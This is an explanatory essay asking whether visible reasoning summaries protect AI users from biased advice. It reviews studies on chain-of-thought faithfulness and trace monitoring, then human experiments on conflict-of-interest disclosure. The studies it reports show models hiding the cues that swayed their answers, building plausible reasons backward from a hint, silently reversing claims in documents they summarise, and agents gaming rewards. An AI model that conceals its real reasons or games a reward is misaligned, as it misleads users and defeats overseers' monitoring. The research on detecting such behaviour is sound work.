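# Visible reasoning summaries: do they protect users from model bias or disguise it?

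## What is a reasoning summary, and how could it protect a user?

A reasoning summary is a short account of how an AI assistant worked towards an answer. It usually sits above the answer, collapsed under a label such as "Thinking". It condenses the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), a longer text that the language model writes before it answers. Reasoning models are language models trained to write such a trace first. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and from the start showed users a summary instead of the trace.

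A reasoning summary is the only view most users get of how an assistant reached its answer. When they ask which phone to buy or how a ballot measure would affect rents, the answer is sometimes biased towards a sponsor, a party, or what they already believed. A summary that disclosed this bias would help them judge the answer, as a broker's disclosed commission should help an investor judge the broker's advice. But if the summary omitted the bias and gave respectable reasons instead, users could be worse off than if they had seen only the answer.

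### How a trace becomes a summary

The trace is ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains that training teaches the model to write out its working before its answer. Special markers separate the two, and the software around the model uses them to send the trace to a separate stream. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that anyone can download and run, put the trace between a pair of tags, according to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to one of the programs that run such models. The trace is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, which is why it improves results on hard problems.

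Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, shapes what goes into the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. These habits help the model produce correct answers, but a trace can be very useful to the model without showing what swayed the answer.

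A second model then writes the summary. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it cannot correct a misleading one. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also sells access to Claude, and its *Extended thinking* warns customers that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. A test of how well summaries match traces could therefore go out of date even if the model that gives the advice stays the same.

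Some summaries help a reader check the answer and others don't, as two samples from the companies' own guides show. Anthropic asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary gives three divisions with remainders and the result, 21, which anyone who can do long division can check. OpenAI asks its model for the capital of France. That summary calls the answer a well-known fact, mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to be brief. A reader learns something about tone but gets no help in checking the answer. Advice about phones or mortgages is more like the second case, because arithmetic can't settle it.

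The Claude app shows a "Thinking" indicator with a timer while the model works, and then an expandable section above the response. Anthropic tells users to click on that section to see the summary, and users who don't click see only the answer.

### What the providers show, and why

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of reasoning traces but withhold the traces themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also describes this practice. The main developers of open-weight models, which users can download, show the traces.

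OpenAI has hidden the trace since its first reasoning model. It wanted to be able to monitor the trace, and gave signs of "manipulating the user" as an example of what it might one day look for. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so the company decided against training the trace to follow policy or please readers, and it did not want to show the public the unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. Under this plan, OpenAI watches for manipulation, while the user who might be manipulated sees only a summary. Developers who build on OpenAI's models get the summary only if they request it. The guide that documents this option also describes limits on reusing hidden reasoning, which are meant to guard against distillation (training one model on another's output).

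Anthropic started with the opposite approach, announcing in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its raw trace. The company chose this because users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between what the model thought and what it said, and many people found the traces fascinating. It also acknowledged that attackers might study the traces to get around safeguards, and that a model that learned its thoughts were visible might start to hide some of them. Finally, it warned that, on its results so far, traces very often leave out things that influenced the model's decision, so a user who checks a trace for bias could miss it.

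Anthropic switched to summaries with the next generation, Claude 4. Its current guide gives the reason as "preventing misuse" and does not elaborate. From Claude 5 onwards, developers receive even the summary only if they request it, and the main benefit Anthropic gives for omitting it is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Several recent Claude models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer. In 2025 the company had suggested a compromise in which the thoughts would stay private by default, but the model would be trained to be truthful when someone asked about them. That might be more useful than a summary to a user who suspects a biased answer, because the user could ask the model directly.

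Google's API returns only summaries of the reasoning for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and only when the developer turns them on. Google's *Gemini thinking* presents these summaries as insight into the model's process and as an aid for debugging unexpected answers. Google notes that a summary can be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, returns the whole trace in a field beside the answer, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists thinking as on by default. An older version of the company's guide said this was meant to let users "view, display, and distill it", whereas OpenAI guards against distillation. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, also puts its trace in a separate field, according to Google Cloud's *オープンモデルの思考*, a Japanese guide to reasoning in open models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine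 can read everything it writes, so the trace would be hard to keep secret in any case. An app built on such a model can still hide the trace from its customers.

None of these reasons is to warn people about biased advice, so summaries were not designed to serve as disclosures. The closest reasons are Anthropic's hope in 2025 that users would check answers and Google's remark about debugging.

### Bias, conflict of interest and disclosure

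Model bias, as the term is used here, means a systematic lean in answers that does not serve the user's question. One slip is an error. A lean shows up across many answers, and usually in the same direction. Four invented cases illustrate the main kinds:

- Commercial: a travel assistant puts a hotel chain that pays its operator first, although the user asked for the cheapest clean room near the station.
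- Political: asked for both sides of a rent-control proposal, a model develops three arguments for one side and gives the other a single weak sentence.
- Demographic: a model suggests a lower starting salary for the same CV when the name at the top changes from a man's to a woman's.
- Agreement with the user: someone writes that antibiotics will surely clear up their cold and asks which one to request, and the model names one.

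A conflict of interest is a clash between an adviser's duty to the person advised and the adviser's own gain. A doctor has one if a drug company pays for each patient the doctor enrols in a trial. The doctor's advice may still be sound, because the conflict is in the situation, while bias is in the advice itself. Advice can also be biased without a conflict of interest, as when a model recommends a lower salary for someone because she is a woman and nobody profits. The hotel case involves both, although the gain goes to the company that operates the assistant rather than to the model.

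Disclosure means telling the advisee about a conflict of interest or a bias. A human adviser normally discloses the conflict ("I receive a commission on this fund") and leaves the advisee to guess how much it has biased the advice. A reasoning summary could in principle also describe that bias, or it could omit both the conflict and the bias.

### Four conditions for protection

Suppose that an answer is biased. For the summary to protect the person who reads it, four things have to happen in order.

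1. The trace states the bias. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reports what in fact determined the answer. Mentioning the cause is not quite enough. "The operator lists this chain as a partner" is a fact about the prompt, whereas "I am ranking it first because it is a partner" tells the user what went wrong.
2. The summary keeps the statement. Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. An admission of bias may be half a sentence in a trace of several pages, and a summarising model could reasonably take it for a detail. If the trace never mentioned the bias, a summary of that trace has nothing to pass on.
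3. The user reads it. In many products this takes a click, and in some the developer has not requested a summary at all.
4. The user corrects by roughly the right amount. Say that an assistant on a dealer's website values a used car at $12,000 when a fair price is $10,000. A buyer who knocks off $500 still overpays by $1,500, and one who knocks off $5,000 loses a car that was worth buying at a fair price. A summary admitting that the dealer's price list influenced the valuation would give the direction of the error and leave its size open.

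The chance that all four happen is a product:

P(protected) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the trace includes a statement of the bias half the time (0.5), the summary keeps that statement in 70% of those cases (0.7), 40% of users read it (0.4), and half of those readers correct for the bias by about the right amount (0.5). The product is 0.07, so the summary would protect users from seven out of every 100 biased answers.

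None of those four figures is especially low on its own. But even with 0.9 at every step, the product is only about 0.66, so a third of the biased answers still get through. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. If every user in the example read every summary, protection would rise only from 7% to 17.5%, because the trace or the summary would still have left out most of the biases.

### Discounting, over-trust and laundering

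A user given a reasoning summary can respond in three ways. They may discount the advice, adjusting their own judgment for the bias they believe it contains. They may ignore the summary and reach the same judgment they would have reached from the answer alone. Or they may trust the answer more, either because the reasons look impartial or because admitting a bias seems honest.

The seven-in-100 figure is too generous because it leaves out over-trust. With the same invented numbers, the summary fails to mention the bias in 65 of the 100 cases. If 40% of users read those summaries too, 26 people read a tidy explanation of a biased answer with no hint that anything is wrong. If more than seven of them accept advice they would otherwise have rejected, the summaries have misled more people than they protected.

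Laundering here means making a biased answer look impartial by attaching plausible, neutral reasons to it. The travel assistant's summary might cite the hotel's central location, good reviews and flexible cancellation. All of these could be true even if the hotel is listed first because its owner paid. This can happen without anyone intending it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a case in which researchers gave Claude a difficult maths problem with a wrong hint. Claude wrote out convincing steps that led to the hinted result. When the researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had not done the calculation and had worked backwards from the hint to produce the steps. A faithful summary of Claude's written steps would have passed the false reasoning on to the user.

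Because of laundering, a rise in users' trust is no evidence of protection. What counts is which answers they accept:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | Appropriate reliance | Good advice wasted |
| **Biased or wrong answer** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

In another example with invented numbers, users see 100 answers, half of them good and half bad. Without a summary, they accept 30 good answers and 20 bad ones. They therefore make the right decision 60 times, accepting 30 good answers and rejecting 30 bad ones. With a persuasive summary, they accept 40 good answers and 30 bad ones. Acceptance rises from 50 to 70, and a survey would probably find that people liked the feature, but users still make only 60 right decisions and accept ten more bad answers. An informative summary might instead lead them to accept 40 good answers and 10 bad ones. Total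 acceptance would stay at 50, so a measure of trust would show no change, but right decisions would rise to 80.

Palod and colleagues define a measure that separates persuasive summaries from informative ones. They call it false trust, the share of incorrect answers among those a user judges correct. In this example, false trust is 40% without a summary, about 43% with the persuasive summary and 20% with the informative one. The researchers point out that a user can keep false trust very low by rejecting nearly every answer. A fair test therefore also has to count how many correct answers the user rejected.

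## Do reasoning traces and summaries mention what biased the answer?

Reasoning traces and summaries often don't mention what biased the answer. Researchers have planted hints that change a model's answer and then checked whether the trace mentions them. It does in about a quarter to nine tenths of cases, depending on the model, the hint and how strictly the researchers define a mention. Biases that nobody planted, such as a preference for female job applicants, can also change decisions without appearing in the trace. Almost all of this work studies traces, so there is much less evidence on summaries.

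### How a cue test works

The real cause of a model's answer is hard to establish, so researchers supply one. They add a cue to the prompt, meaning something that points to a particular answer. Then they look at whether the answer moves and whether the trace mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
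2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed, and changed to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the cue.

The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = (cases where the cue moved the answer and the trace acknowledges it) ÷ (cases where the cue moved the answer)

In an invented example, a model is asked which planet has the shortest day and correctly answers Jupiter. A second prompt adds the cue that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Saturn, and the model now answers Saturn. The case counts as faithful if the trace reads "the two are close, and the professor is an expert, so Saturn". It counts as unfaithful if the trace compares the planets' rotation periods, gets Saturn's wrong and never mentions the professor. If the model sticks with Jupiter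 or switches to Mars, the case is excluded because the cue didn't lead the model to Saturn.

Young asked each model 498 questions with five cues in words, for a total of 29,880 runs. The answer moved to the cue's option in 10,276 of them, about a third, and the other runs drop out of the test. Some of those changes may be accidental, because a model can switch to the cue's option for unrelated reasons. The model is then marked down for not mentioning a cue that had no effect. The test also leaves out every case where the cue supported the answer the model would have given anyway.

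### The first results

Turpin and colleagues ran the early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed, by asking ordinary models to think step by step. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they arranged the options so that the correct choice was always at the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even where it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

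The same study also tested social stereotypes, which are closer to what a user would worry about. The models read ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence about each, and had to say which of them had done something. The researchers then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models sometimes chose the stereotyped person both times and justified each choice with whatever evidence was available. The stereotype did not appear in their explanations.

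Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

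### What newer tests find

Young's overall rate was much higher, at 69.7%. The models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The difference between the two studies isn't clear evidence of rapid progress, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and the new judging criteria were broader. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and they favour newer models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat DeepSeek-R1 by 15 points, and Qwen3.5-27B beat the older QwQ-32B by 12. Size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

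The kind of cue and the method of counting both mattered a lot. Young scored each trace in two ways. Under the looser method, a trace passed if it contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and only unclear cases went to a panel of three models. The stricter method used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue.

| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Acknowledged, stricter count | Acknowledged, looser count |
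|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, nearly every trace passed the looser count, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. In the rest, the model seems to have noted the opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts traces more usefully, into three groups: the hint does not appear, it appears but no step depends on it, or at least one step uses it as a reason. Only a trace in the last group shows a user what influenced the answer, though a bare mention might still help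 a suspicious reader work it out.

Models acknowledged cues that looked like cheating more often than cues that looked like social pressure. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young cites, found an even larger difference between harmful and helpful hints. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the harmful hints 94.6% of the time and the helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A list of partner hotels or a user's opinion about antibiotics looks much more like ordinary context than like a stolen answer key. So the lower figures in the table are probably the better guide for commercial bias and agreement with the user.

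### Biases that nobody planted

A model might handle a real bias differently from a planted cue. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for real biases in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students.

A language model read a sample of the applications and suggested attributes that might matter, such as gender, religion or a formal tone, so the researchers didn't choose the biases in advance. For each attribute, the system wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that respect, and compared the decisions. The model being tested might approve some applications only when the attribute is present, and others only when it is absent. If the attribute is irrelevant, these two groups should be about the same size, so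 a clear imbalance is evidence of bias. The researchers called the bias unverbalised if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions.

The loan task added one sentence about the applicant's religion to each application. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning for the rejection treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

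Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Only someone who has both can see that the stated reason didn't decide the case. A real applicant gets one decision and one explanation, so even careful reading wouldn't reveal this.

Several models favoured women and minority-associated names across the tasks. The search also found biases that earlier manual work had missed. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement, and both Gemma models preferred loan applications in a formal tone. Most effects were between two and six points. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift, without judging whether it is unfair.

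The method discards every bias that a model mentions often, and there were many, so the 12.4% does not estimate how often models disclose bias in general. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details especially often, bringing up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of Grok's mentions were disclaimers, as in the loan task, where it noted applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant to the decision. The researchers' definition counts such disclaimers as mentions. If the attribute did affect the decision, a user who read the disclaimer would be worse off than one who read nothing about it.

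Checking a trace's logic doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers annotated 257 traces from tests of gender bias, and some logically correct traces still ended in a biased answer. Openly biased statements were only one of several patterns associated with biased answers.

### How models reason when they depart from the task

So far the question has been whether the trace names a cause. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) examines what the reasoning looks like when a model silently does something other than what the user asked. Models had to summarise 940 documents, each in two versions, one with a claim that models accept and one with a claim that they reject, such as that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. In both cases the summary should report what the document claims, though the model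 may note its disagreement separately.

When asked directly for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim properly in 99.0% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the others. All 22 models and training checkpoints in the study showed some gap of this kind. In the worst failures, the summary stated the opposite of the document without any sign that it had done so.

The researchers then asked three models to reason before summarising, and a language model sorted the reasoning into seven classes. These are the percentages for documents with claims that models tend to reject:

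| What happened in the reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reasoning, claim reported | 17.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Openly announces a correction | 11.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| No sign that the claim will change | 3.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| Argues that the source is untrustworthy, then doesn't report the claim | 65.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Treats the document as fiction or a hypothetical | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
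| Works out its own answer and reports that | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Resolves to report the claim, then changes it anyway | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The last row covers responses in which the reasoning was sound but the answer departed from it, which almost never happened. Even in a version of the experiment without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the highest overall rate was 0.4%. It didn't happen at all when the researchers used real posts containing health misinformation.

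When a model reasons explicitly towards doing the task as asked, it nearly always does it, which is partly good news. But it also means that a user who compares the reasoning with the answer will rarely find a contradiction, because the model has already departed from the task in its reasoning. With Claude, the reader would at least see that the model distrusted the source, although Zahraei and colleagues consider this pattern dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. With GPT-4o, about half of the departures left no sign.

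### What would a complete trace contain?

A cue test can only catch the cues that someone thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on any particular cue. Call the prompt P, the trace C (for chain of thought) and the answer A. A trace is complete if, once you know the trace, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer:

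I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Written out, it is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

H(A | C) is a reader's uncertainty about the answer after reading only the trace, and H(A | P, C) is their uncertainty after also reading the prompt.

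Suppose a travel assistant's prompt lists the Ridgeway Hotel as a sponsor half of the time. The model recommends the Ridgeway when it is listed as a sponsor and the Station Inn when it isn't. If the trace is the same vague paragraph about price and location in both cases, someone who reads only the trace has to guess between the two hotels, which is one bit of uncertainty. Reading the prompt as well removes that uncertainty, and this one-bit difference means the trace is incomplete. If the trace instead includes "the Ridgeway is a sponsor, so it goes first" whenever the hotel is listed, a reader can tell from the trace alone which hotel the model recommends, and the difference falls to zero.

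A trace can be complete by this definition while hiding the sponsor's influence. Suppose that in the sponsored cases the trace cites the Ridgeway's good reviews and central location and concludes that it is the best choice, without mentioning the sponsor. That trace also determines the answer, so the difference is again zero. The loan decisions may well have the same structure, since the reasoning pointed clearly to each decision and left out religion.

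Jia and colleagues add two more requirements. The trace should be sufficient, so that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known (H(A | C) is low), and necessary, so that altering the trace would change the answer. A laundered trace could also meet both. Barez and colleagues' standard fits disclosure better because it requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor.

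The formal definition is still useful for finding shortcuts that bypass the trace. One way to measure completeness is to hide the prompt from the model while it writes the answer, leaving only the trace, and see how far its answer probabilities move:

D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if hiding the prompt changes nothing. Another measure is how sensitive the answer is to the words of the prompt compared with the words of the trace. Jia and colleagues checked their measures against an ordinary cue test, in which Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the cue test, but a divergence measure for necessity ranked them in the opposite order.

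For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over 1,000 traces by hand, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They judged 23% of the traces with correct answers to be unfaithful (185 of 790), so users can't assume that the reasoning is genuine just because the answer is right. The experts could have missed well-written rationalisations, however, because they could only work from visible signs.

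Some researchers think cue tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint's effect may show up in the steps. In one example, the hinted trace reinterprets "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear. That reading does lead to the hinted answer, so in that sense the trace is accurate. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the related possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without any single sentence revealing it. The paper reruns the model from different points in the trace to see where the likely answer starts to shift.

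Barez and colleagues acknowledge that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable degree of it a danger. That strict standard seems right for disclosure. A researcher can spot the strange reading of "electrical path" by comparing the hinted trace with the unhinted one, but a user sees only the hinted trace, with a slightly odd argument and no sign of where it came from.

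### When the task needs the reasoning

The best reply to this evidence is that most cue tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything down. If the model already has an answer, the trace can play no part in producing it. On a hard problem, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the trace is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues make this argument and accept that how faithful a trace is depends on the task.

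Some evidence supports the view. Baker and colleagues, whom they cite, could detect from AI agents' traces that the agents were gaming their reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A five-week course project, *Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, adds a small result. When a task needed the reasoning, a misleading cue almost never changed the answer in any of the three model families tested. In those cases the reasoning prevents the bias, so there is nothing to disclose.

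The October 2026 paper that sorts hints into three groups argues that monitoring can fail even when the reasoning is necessary for solving the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that a necessary trace can still leave out some of the information the model used.

The bigger difficulty for users is that everyday advice often doesn't need much reasoning. A model can pick one of two hotels straight away. To compare 40 mortgages, it has to work out fees and total costs, and a careful reader could check those sums if the trace included them. But the model also has to decide how much a low monthly payment matters compared with the freedom to repay early, and a lender's sponsorship could bias that judgement in a single step without changing any of the sums. Slightly favouring a sponsor takes no planning, so it is less likely to show up in the trace than gaming a reward, which can take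 planning that tends to leave a record.

Reading a trace more closely may not help when it leaves out the real cause of the answer. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks of this kind, and both AI monitors and human reviewers frequently did no better than chance on them.

### What is lost between trace and summary?

No published study appears to have measured how often summaries keep a trace's mention of a bias. Keeping that mention is the second of the four conditions for protection, and the 70% in the earlier example remains an invented number.

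A summary could leave out a trace's admission of bias. Suppose the trace reads: "The Ridgeway is a partner. The Station Inn is £30 cheaper and closer, and the user wants the cheapest. Partners go first, though. The Ridgeway has good reviews." A short summary might read: "Compared two hotels near the station and chose the Ridgeway for its good reviews." This omits the partnership and the other hotel's lower price, which alone would have warned the user. It also presents the reviews as the reason for the choice, although they were an afterthought in the trace.

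The omission might also be systematic. A summariser has to report a text, and Zahraei and colleagues found that models often fail to do this accurately when the text contains objectionable claims. The most extreme example was Tulu-3 70B after preference training (which teaches a model to favour the responses that people or other models rate more highly). It reversed 46.9% of the objectionable claims about health, science and social groups without indicating the change. A trace that says "a lower salary is fine because she is a woman" contains that sort of claim. A summariser might soften it or leave it out, and the user would lose the most important evidence that the answer was biased. The study didn't test summaries of traces, so this is only a plausible risk.

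Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries providers display.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to write shorter traces and found that monitoring worked about as well as before unless the traces became far shorter than the original model's average. This finding may not apply to summaries, because a model that learns to reason briefly still has to write down what it needs for the answer, while a summariser works after the fact and can omit anything, including the step that decided the answer.

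Young comes closest to measuring how much is lost before it reaches the user, having searched both the traces and the final answers for words that referred to the cue. About 87.5% of the traces contained them, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this to mean that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it when they write the answer. A more innocent explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which leaves little room to mention the cue. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. A good summary could restore many of them, which is an argument for having summaries.

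Asking the model to explain itself in the answer may not be a good substitute for reading its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers added reasons to the trace for leaving something out of the answer, such as that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The inserted text affected the answers, and the models didn't disclose it. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared hidden reasoning with reasoning that models wrote out in their visible answers. The two differed systematically, for example in how often the model checked its work or abandoned an approach. For some models, one or two such features were enough to distinguish hidden from visible reasoning with over 90% accuracy.

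Young has published the raw outputs, which include 7,161 traces that acknowledge the cue by the stricter count. Researchers could easily have several models summarise these traces and count how many summaries still say that the cue affected the answer. That would give a first estimate of how often summarisers in general keep the acknowledgement. The summarisers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use may behave differently, and those companies are best placed to test them because they have both the traces and the summaries.

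## Do people correct enough for biased advice when the conflict of interest is disclosed?

People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest tend to correct for it too little or not at all. In the best-known experiments, they ended up worse off than people who didn't know about the conflict, because advisers gave more biased advice once it was disclosed. Later experiments found that reputation, penalties and professional norms can restrain advisers, but there is much less evidence that anything teaches advisees to correct properly.

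This research on human advisers bears on the fourth condition for protection, that the user corrects by roughly the right amount. The experimenters showed a plain statement of the conflict to every advisee assigned to receive one, but in everyday life many people may never notice such a disclosure.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to study disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full procedure and figures.

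The 147 participants, all undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, played either an estimator or an adviser. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote a suggested value on a form, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator. Estimators didn't know the range and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

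Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate. The advisers' pay varied between three groups:

- Aligned pay: advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and the form told the estimator so.
- Hidden conflict: advisers earned more the further the estimate lay above the true value, up to $5.50, and the form didn't mention it.
- Disclosed conflict: advisers had the same incentive to push estimates up, and a note in large, bold, underlined type below the suggestion told the estimator about it.

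Each adviser also wrote down a private best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
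| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators departed further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11; the usual threshold is 0.05). Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed significance.

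In the table, the average estimate with disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the true average, but the typical error was larger than in either of the other groups. Estimates that are far too high and far too low can average out to the right figure. People also tend to undervalue jars of coins. Even advisers with no reason to mislead guessed $15.62 on average, so inflated advice sometimes pulled an estimate towards the truth. To correct for this, Cain recalculated the errors using the private guesses of the advisers with aligned pay as the correct values. The average error was then $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one, so the tendency to undervalue the jars doesn't explain why estimates were worse with disclosure.

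In the last three rounds, the experimenter announced each jar's true value afterwards. Estimators earned slightly less in those rounds than in earlier ones, and advisers earned slightly more. Neither change was significant, but three rounds are too few to rule out learning from this feedback.

### How much correction would have been enough?

Suppose an adviser adds a bias b to the true value V, and the advisee subtracts a correction c:

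advice = V + b

estimate = V + b − c

remaining error = b − c

Disclosure helps only if it raises the estimators' correction, c, by more than it raises the advisers' bias, b. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure raised b from $3.32 to $7.10, taking each adviser's private guess as unbiased. Estimators therefore had to subtract $3.78 more to be no worse off. The gap between advice and estimate grew by only $2.47, about two thirds of that amount. The $1.31 shortfall is close to the $1.33 rise in the average estimate. But the gap measures correction only roughly, because it includes estimates both above and below the advice.

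Disclosure can leave a buyer paying more even if it makes the buyer correct more. In the earlier used-car example, the buyer took $500 off the $12,000 valuation and paid $11,500. Suppose a notice about the dealer's interest leads the buyer to take off $1,000 instead, but the dealer responds to the notice by raising the valuation to $13,000. The buyer now pays $12,000, which is $500 more than before, despite doubling the correction.

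The formula also covers the mistake of correcting too much. If the advice is good, b is zero, so any correction makes the estimate worse. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) uses the term "blind spot" for the effect of disclosure on relationships with advisers who give good advice.

### The house-price study and its replication

In the coin-jar experiment, estimators had so little information that they could hardly have protected themselves. People also undervalued the coins, so discounting the advice could move an estimate away from the right answer. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) addressed both problems by using houses instead.

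As Cain describes the study, 261 people took part in a task that involved estimating the sale prices of four Pittsburgh homes, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators had a photograph, a map and details such as the floor area and number of bedrooms. Advisers also had the tax-assessed value and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser worked with the same estimator on all four homes, so an adviser who exaggerated risked losing the estimator's trust. Advisers with a conflict to disclose had to copy the disclosure statement by hand under their suggestion.

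Advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when the conflict was hidden and $51,562 above when it was disclosed. Estimators therefore had to subtract about $20,200 more to offset the increase. This time they did discount significantly more, but only by about $14,400. Their average estimate rose by about $8,400, which was not statistically significant, but their earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

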